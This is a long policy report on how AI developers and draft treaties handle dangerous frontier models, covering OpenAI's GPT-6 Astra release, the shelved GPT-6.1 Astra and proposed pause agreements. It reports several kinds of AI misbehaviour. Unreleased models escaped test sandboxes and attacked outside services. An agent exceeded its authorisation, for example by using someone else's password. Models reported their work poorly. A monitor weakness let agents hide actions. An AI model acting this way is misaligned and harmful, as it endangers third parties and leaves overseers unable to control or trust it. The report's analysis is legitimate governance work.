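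A two-week wait would probably slow research only a little. If a new model makes capability research twice as fast as the old one did, researchers who spend 14 days with the old model do what would have taken seven days with the new one, so they lose a week. With a wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's proposed range, they would lose more than five weeks. The loss is smaller if testing would have kept the new model out of use for part of that time anyway. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei regards the 14 days as a small first step. In November, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters had demanded a complete ban on recursive self-improvement.

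The exemption for safety research is hard to police, because the same work can often improve both safety and capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better research assistant. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research.

### Why Amodei rejects a halt

Anthropic took all four measures on its own authority, with no international body involved. Amodei does not think this is enough for the whole industry, because one careless company could endanger the public even if the rest behaved well. He wants an American law that would let regulators block a model's commercial release, or its training and internal use, if the risk was unacceptable. He has considered limiting the computing power companies may use for research, but he prefers to stop models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, since this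 would reward developers for making safer technology. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested a federal standards centre might decide when a pause was necessary.

Such a law would replace the developer's judgment with a national regulator's approval. Amodei does not propose making release wait for an international framework. In the November essay he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

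His first reason, like the earlier objection about rival states, does not apply to a pause that China had joined and both sides could verify. In his response to the essay, thezvi therefore asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. The essay does not answer this. The second reason is a stronger argument against halting development than against withholding one dangerous model. Amodei evidently accepts withholding such a model, since he has just announced that step.

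The third reason matters most, because even an agreement among all states would be unnecessary if developers could make their systems safe without it. Amodei does not say what evidence would convince him that they could not. His promise to stop has the same weakness as the original Responsible Scaling Policy, because it relies on the company to recognise the danger itself and then act against its commercial interest. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic made another pledge in June, to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blog dismissed the pledge, arguing that one of them would always refuse.

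Amodei's three-step plan ends in global coordination. In his November version of the last step, the United States pursues cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He also welcomed the two governments' moves towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But he wrote in September that the steps need not happen in strict order and that some might be much harder than others. Anthropic could follow the whole plan and still release its next frontier model to the public before any international rules existed.

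## OpenAI: a restricted model and a shelved one

In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its highest level of danger. Four weeks later it held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised. Both times, OpenAI set the standard and judged whether the model met it. That summer, models OpenAI had not released broke into other companies' computers, which no rule about release could have prevented.

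### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own safety framework. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In each area OpenAI looks for capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the High level makes an existing danger considerably worse, while a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. For cybersecurity, the duties at each level are roughly these:

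| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful software flaws and ways to exploit them | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Duties during development | Security controls, plus protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard, then use of those safeguards |
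| Duties before external deployment | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same test, with stronger safeguards |

The halt at the Critical level is stricter than a release rule because it also stops training. But it lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified a standard.

An internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside experts may test a model or its safeguards if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

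OpenAI, like Google DeepMind, may loosen its rules in response to a rival. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. If the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that last condition with very few.

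### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that, after a few days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was therefore pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

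OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

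OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It continued training and testing that met the new security rules, although the framework calls for halting development until a Critical standard exists. The company could reply that in early August it had only failed to rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and that its safeguards were ready by the time it confirmed this. Outsiders can't check that reply, because OpenAI did not announce when it finished specifying the standard.

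In 2025 OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. Two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition of Critical, apparently without publishing a new version first.

The company confirmed the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web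 page, and another that gave an ordinary account full control of a well-defended operating system.

OpenAI announced in the same post, 25 days after the first warning, that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Much of its evidence compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and left bait in the surrounding security systems. With its usual protections off, Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

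These are large improvements, but a determined attacker can try more than once. If 20 attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would get past the model's refusals is 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past stricter treatment of risky accounts and programs that check conversations. The refusal rate alone therefore does not show that Astra was unsafe, but it is a reason to define "sufficiently minimize" with a number or have an outsider judge whether the standard is met. OpenAI gave no refusal rate below which it would have withheld the model.

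Astra went on general release in early September, and Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* appeared the day after the announcement. The public version has safeguards that block advanced hacking work. A small group of testers got fuller access, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The framework allows this arrangement, since OpenAI may argue that a model is safe because the people with access will not misuse it.

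Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review a flagged action before the model continues. In other companies' software that runs on Astra, the task stops instead.

In practice, OpenAI's highest danger level set conditions for releasing a model rather than keeping it off the market. The conditions did lead the company to delay valuable work and spend a good deal on protections. In August it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. But OpenAI wrote the conditions, ran most of the published tests and decided that Astra had passed. It promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, but its announcements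 gave them no veto.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it said it would not, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had also fallen short in how it reported its work to users.

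Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness". Suppose an AI agent repairing a program for a user lacks permission to open a file it needs. A lazy agent gives up, while a persistent one looks for a way round and might use a password it found in somebody else's folder. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which made its weakness on authorisation matter more. If such a model also describes its work badly, the user may never learn that it used the password.

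This kind of fault is harder to contain with a restricted release. Identity checks can keep a hacking tool away from criminals, but an agent that exceeds its instructions can harm even an honest, carefully chosen customer, so holding the whole model back was a reasonable response. Jain gave no scores and did not say what standard the model had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether it failed narrowly or badly, or whether it was worse in these respects than the Astra already on sale.

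The timing suggests that the decision had some downside for OpenAI. Its annual conference for software developers opened the next day, with a keynote by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and a new model would have been an obvious thing to show. But the decision also came a day before AI executives met President Trump, as The Siasat Daily pointed out, when companies were under pressure over the behaviour of their agents and caution was good publicity. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up only the improvement between one version and the next. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether the company would hold back a model that had no close substitute.

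News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or dropped it. On 18 November OpenAI was still saying that it needed more time, which sounds like a delay. It has given no new date, and it does not appear to have released the model by the end of November. It may never need to release GPT-6.1 Astra, because a later model could pass the tests first. OpenAI could then release that model instead, without ever deciding to abandon Astra.

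### Harm from unreleased models

In July, some of OpenAI's models broke out of the environment where it was testing how well they could hack, and reached the internet. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra was not involved. Axios attributed the Hugging Face break-in to another unreleased model, while CBS News counted two models. In both accounts, the attack did not depend on anyone outside OpenAI having access to the models involved.

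OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the company was running models internally with weaker safeguards than it gave its customers, much as Stix and colleagues had feared in 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools.

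OpenAI then extended the monitoring. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. In August the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff were to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, so an agent might keep running for up to an hour after detection.

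In the next escape, on 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The company has since built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This speeds up only the shutdown itself, because a person or a monitor must first notice that something is wrong.

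OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training and internal use restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until about three weeks later. GPT-6.1 Astra stayed on hold after training resumed.

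The 11-day pause made software safer well beyond OpenAI. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems, and some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. Its maintainers had fixed the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version.

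Outsiders have checked only part of the repair work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

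To prevent the July attack or the September escape, a policy would have had to set conditions for training and testing, as OpenAI's framework already does at the Critical level.

### The essay of 30 November

A few hours after Amodei published his second essay on slowing down, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. They argue that even a system that shared human values perfectly might escape human control if people could no longer understand it.

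They also propose requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The rule would apply to building a system as well as selling one. Altman and Brockman cite the September pause as a reason to apply the rule to all developers. OpenAI had stopped "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals kept to similar standards.

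To measure capability they favour perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

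The measure is precise but hard to use across companies. Suppose two models assign a passage the same total probability, 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 2,000, their perplexities are 2⁴ (16) and 2² (4), although they predicted the passage equally well. Developers could correct for this by agreeing on a unit and a set of test passages, but they would also have to keep those passages out of the training data.

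In a 22 November essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). He accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories. He also accepts that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites a TechCrunch article. A company could therefore stay below a perplexity limit while making its model much better at science or hacking. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but they come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

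Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to be based on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat on this test" in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing anything. Monitorability is a sensible place to start because OpenAI's other protections depend heavily on monitoring, and the company finds its models harder to monitor as they become more capable.

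But the essay does not give the perplexity at which the first threshold lies, or the share of bad behaviour a monitor must catch before a developer may pass that threshold. Nor does it explain how to turn a score for predicting text into a measure of how far a system exceeds people. Altman and Brockman leave that larger question to society, without proposing how society would decide it. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

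The essay also sets no date by which developers should agree on the thresholds, and it contains no promise that OpenAI will stop at the first threshold if they have not agreed. Its firmest commitment is that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Presumably OpenAI itself would judge whether a particular system gave up human control.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman also do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. OpenAI was more definite in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which argued that the world would probably need an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority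 would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer could deploy them. Altman still speaks of a role for governments, and in September 2026 he urged countries at the UN Security Council to adopt shared standards for frontier AI. But the November essay proposes no authority that could keep a system off the market.

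## Draft agreements and what an adequate framework would contain

A developer that withholds a model until an adequate international framework exists needs some idea of what would count as adequate. Since 2025, campaigners and researchers have published proposals ranging from a single sentence to a full treaty text. Most deal with building AI systems rather than releasing them.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

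In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, religious leaders, retired officials and celebrities. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The campaign defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Because the ban would cover development, it would apply at a much earlier stage than a rule against release.

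The statement does not say who would impose the ban or who would decide when it could end. It also does not specify which scientists count, how large a majority makes a consensus, or which countries' publics must agree. It is unclear, for example, whether American public support would be enough to approve a system that also affected China. The 2015 summit statement on heritable genome editing had a similar gap, and within three years a scientist had decided on his own that he could proceed.

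States could appoint a council of experts to settle the scientific question, but they might not accept its answer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that governments may weigh mass unemployment and human extinction differently from the council, or may be more or less cautious. He expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

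Public support is hard to measure too. The institute's own poll found that 5% of Americans supported current unregulated development and 73% wanted robust regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not quite show that, because some of the other 95% may have no opinion.

Critics have objected that a one-sided moratorium would help China and that a ban would sacrifice the technology's benefits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and signatory, replied that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His reply answers people who think the signatories oppose AI as such, but it does not answer the objection about China, because a safety requirement in one country restrains only that country's developers.

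Several signatories say that controllable AI tools for medicine, energy and education can provide the benefits people want without superintelligence. Bengio, however, says that advances in frontier AI could help solve major global problems, and he wants scientists to work out how to build systems that cannot harm people.

### A halt led by the United States and China

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a ban on superintelligence has to limit something else that inspectors can measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the computing power used for training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take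 decades. Their draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

The agreement would begin with the United States and China. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could add members later and would make decisions by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, it could change the limits for 30 days without waiting for the council.

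The draft counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
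| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum.

Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits, so countries would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors into a declared facility. Private owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in training. At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster could do a modest training run but would be too slow for a forbidden run to be practical.

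Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them. The draft would normally deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which gives them a reason to join.

Better training methods could defeat these controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would achieve what takes a hundred times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but because of this risk their draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips.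 Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

The drafters think a research ban is enforceable partly because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. Officials could interview them and track where they work, and whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on this part of the draft but leaves open which kinds of research governments should restrict. Where to draw the line would probably cause many disputes, since a method for training a better medical model may also improve a general one.

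If one country suspects another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council can then order an inspection, with access within 24 hours. Penalties start with tighter monitoring and economic sanctions. As a last resort, a country may sabotage or bomb the facilities of anyone trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the offender has joined the agreement. The other members promise not to retaliate.

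The consensus rule makes these provisions weakest against the two leading powers, China and the United States, where they matter most. Each could block inspections of its own sites and stop the council from finding it in breach. Enforcement between them would depend on their own intelligence services and on threats of force between countries with nuclear weapons.

The halt has no fixed end. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might end when alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and states have strong controls against misuse and a closely monitored joint project. They say these conditions are open to debate. A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must first give up or disable its larger AI chip clusters. Neither superpower seems likely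 to comply with that requirement after deciding to leave.

One of the draft's assumptions now looks doubtful. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence much just by running, so the agreement could concentrate on training. By autumn 2026, Amodei was writing that AI was accelerating the development of its successors, and METR's review of Anthropic's data suggested the same. If they are right, inspectors would also have to check what existing models are doing, which Scher and colleagues say would need more invasive controls.

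*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticises the argument for having a treaty at all in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book whose warning also opens the MIRI draft. The paper finds that the book argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but gives much less support for the claims that a treaty is the best way to prevent this and that states must adopt one now.

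Scher and colleagues warn that the longer states wait, the more chips there will be to track and the more likely governments are to have built secret facilities. They also list the agreement's downsides, including the loss of useful AI capabilities, the American lead and some secrecy. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a version in conference proceedings in July, they still said that the political will did not exist.

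### A treaty that lets development continue

Eight months before MIRI's draft came out, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier ideas and recommended a conditional treaty that was less restrictive than MIRI's. Developers could keep building models above a compute threshold if the models and the companies passed regular audits.

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would examine each system during development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers used. The treaty would need both the United States and China to join, and would ideally cover military models.

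The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes set the compute threshold. The other proposals they reviewed set it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of those proposals would also set a second, higher limit above which only an international laboratory could work, but the conditional treaty has no such exemption.

The treaty is ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. Under one provision, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. Under another, states must pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which seems to require evidence of danger. If testers cannot confidently judge whether a model's risk is acceptable, the model would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. Supporters of default non-deployment would want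 the first rule.

Doubtful cases would be common. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. The treaty would let institutes ask for a safety case showing that risks are below a stated level, as regulators in other industries do. The American nuclear regulator aims to keep the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

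Each institute might also be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. Governments would then have to accept one another's results. China, for example, would have to rely on an American institute's tests of an American company's model. Using inspectors from several countries, as the MIRI draft proposes, would reduce this reliance but expose more commercial and military secrets.

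### Plan A and how long a pause can last

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan's central demand as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would keep scaling up slowly.

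Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal under which the two countries would jointly regulate frontier AI. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), a written summary of Luisa Rodriguez's podcast interview with Kokotajlo, explains that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what was happening. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it. They could prepare for this by giving each other kill switches, or by building new data centres in third countries. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have criticised the plan because they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

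A pause may also become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. In the example, computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root. After two years, each country has 16 times as much computing power and could do research four times as fast. If one secretly restarted, it would reach the frozen frontier sooner than it would have at the start of the pause, and the other would have less time to respond.

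The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. With less time to respond, the countries must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, the necessary monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Plan A's pause would last about 60 months.

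Gan chose his inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more convincing, and it suggests that an agreement to stop training should also limit growth in computing power. The MIRI draft would allow its council to cap annual chip production for a similar reason.

Finke looks at how an agreement should end. He reviewed the exit provisions of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The Madrid Protocol's condition for lifting the Antarctic mining ban therefore looks unusual. In his assessment, a fixed end date is easy to verify but is poor evidence that the danger has passed. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is much better evidence, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent as a criterion.

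He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If states could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. These terms might help persuade governments to sign, but they are a risky way to decide when to release withheld models. The restrictions could lapse because diplomats had failed to agree, even if no one had shown that the models were safe.

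### Which checks work now

Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible way to verify an agreement, followed by remote sensing, inspections and devices built into chips. Governments already use the first three for other purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites.

Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and electricity use. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large centres that countries could declare. Scher and colleagues think a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their proposed limit of 16 is well below what foreign agencies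 could reliably detect, so enforcing it would depend on each country's police, sales records and whistleblowers.

Inspectors at a declared site must also find out what the chips are doing. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so slow connections between chips can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. This worked with 2025 training methods, but one that needed less communication could get around it.

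Inspectors could also repeat a sample of an operator's declared computing jobs and compare the results. Suppose a company disguises a forbidden training run as 500 ordinary jobs, and inspectors repeat a random 1% of all jobs. If repeating a disguised job always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. This method cannot detect jobs run on undeclared chips.

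Devices built into chips might eventually let inspectors monitor the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to resist tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready in months. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

Methods for verifying research bans and monitoring how finished models are used are less advanced. A few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers might go unnoticed. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor the use of existing models, and they expect it to get harder as the models improve. Internal deployment is one such use, so a framework that covered it would probably need embedded evaluators as well as chip inspectors.

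### Seven tests of adequacy

The proposals differ over how much AI development to allow, but together with the earlier cases they suggest seven questions to ask about any framework. None of the drafts lists the questions in this form. One question is about coverage, because the seabed moratorium never bound the United States. Another is about scope, because OpenAI's unreleased models did damage. The other five come mainly from weaknesses in the drafts and in developers' own policies.

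| Test | MIRI's halt agreement | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: are all capable states and developers bound? | Begins with the United States and China, aims for every state and denies chips to outsiders | Needs the United States and China, and would attract others with trade and shared benefits |
| Scope: are training and internal deployment included? | Covers training and research, but largely permits the use of existing models | Covers development above a threshold, with no separate rule for internal use |
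| Release standard: is it written and testable? | No; it only suggests conditions for ending the halt | Partly; risk must not be "unacceptable", and institutes may set numerical limits |
| Verification: can parties check one another without relying on their word? | Detailed and plausible for large data centres, doubtful for small clusters and research | Lists suitable methods but few details |
| Authority: can a body other than the developer refuse release? | Inspectors can refuse a training run, but there is no procedure for release | Safety institutes can trigger a pause in development, but have no stated power over release |
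| Enforcement: what happens to a violator? | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force; the United States and China can each block a finding against themselves | Each state enforces the rules on its own developers |
| Durability: will it last as politics and technology change? | Unlimited term, adjustable limits and a demanding withdrawal clause | Adjustable threshold, with no stated term or withdrawal rule |

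Neither draft passes every test, and both might allow a withheld model to be released. If a company finished training a dangerous model before the MIRI agreement took effect and withheld it, the agreement would forbid substantial further training. But unless the model counted as superintelligence, the limits on training and chips would not stop the company from selling it. Under the conditional treaty, institutes could get development paused, but the text leaves unclear whether a finished model needs their approval before release. Either draft would need a clause requiring written approval, from a body the developer does not control, for external deployment and high-risk internal use.

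That body would need a standard, and even a precise test can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded on individual tasks, but none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people completed all ten within five days. Under a rule that no tester may succeed on every task, the system would have passed the first trial and failed the second. The standard would have to specify who tests the system, for how long and for what reward, as well as the allowed failure rate.

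### Whether a lighter framework would do

Some researchers think binding treaties will take too long. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards bodies and safety institutes through voluntary codes and declarations, which might lead to firmer agreements later. Supporters cite competition between states, the different approaches of the United States, China and the European Union, and slow ratification as obstacles to a treaty. Another option is a framework convention, in which states agree on broad aims first and negotiate detailed protocols afterwards, as they did with climate change.

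Lighter arrangements could spread common tests and incident reporting fairly quickly. MIRI's own plan begins with measures to build confidence. But a voluntary code gives nobody the power to refuse a release, and countries might miss agreed deadlines, as they have in climate diplomacy. Finke notes that new emissions plans under the Paris Agreement were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 countries had submitted them by September.

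Robert Trager and others have proposed a certification scheme, which Scholefield and colleagues summarise. An international organisation would certify that a country's rules met agreed standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would meet the enforcement test better than a declaration would, without requiring a world regulator to oversee every company. The scheme might be adequate for systems whose harms are serious but recoverable, but it is poorly suited to a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because trade restrictions would come too late.

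### Systems that no framework could make safe

Others think even a strong framework would be inadequate for some systems. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align very advanced AI, so a licence would not make it safe. They also doubt that society could adapt in time, even to cyberattacks, because AI may be able to attack important computer systems before defenders secure them. Finke cites the even stricter view of Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, who thinks humanity should never build AI above certain levels of capability.

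If they are right, a hold should not end just because a framework comes into force. The framework must be able to reject a system indefinitely, as a future Antarctic regime could reject every mine. Their view also favours stopping a system at an earlier stage than release, because thieves or employees could misuse a model that its developer is never allowed to sell.

Nobody can show today that a class of systems will always be unsafe, so a permanent ban might outlast the danger. Governments would probably also be less willing to sign an agreement with no way out. But even without an exit clause, the parties can end a treaty at any time if all of them consent, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes.

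## The international bodies that exist, and why none is adequate

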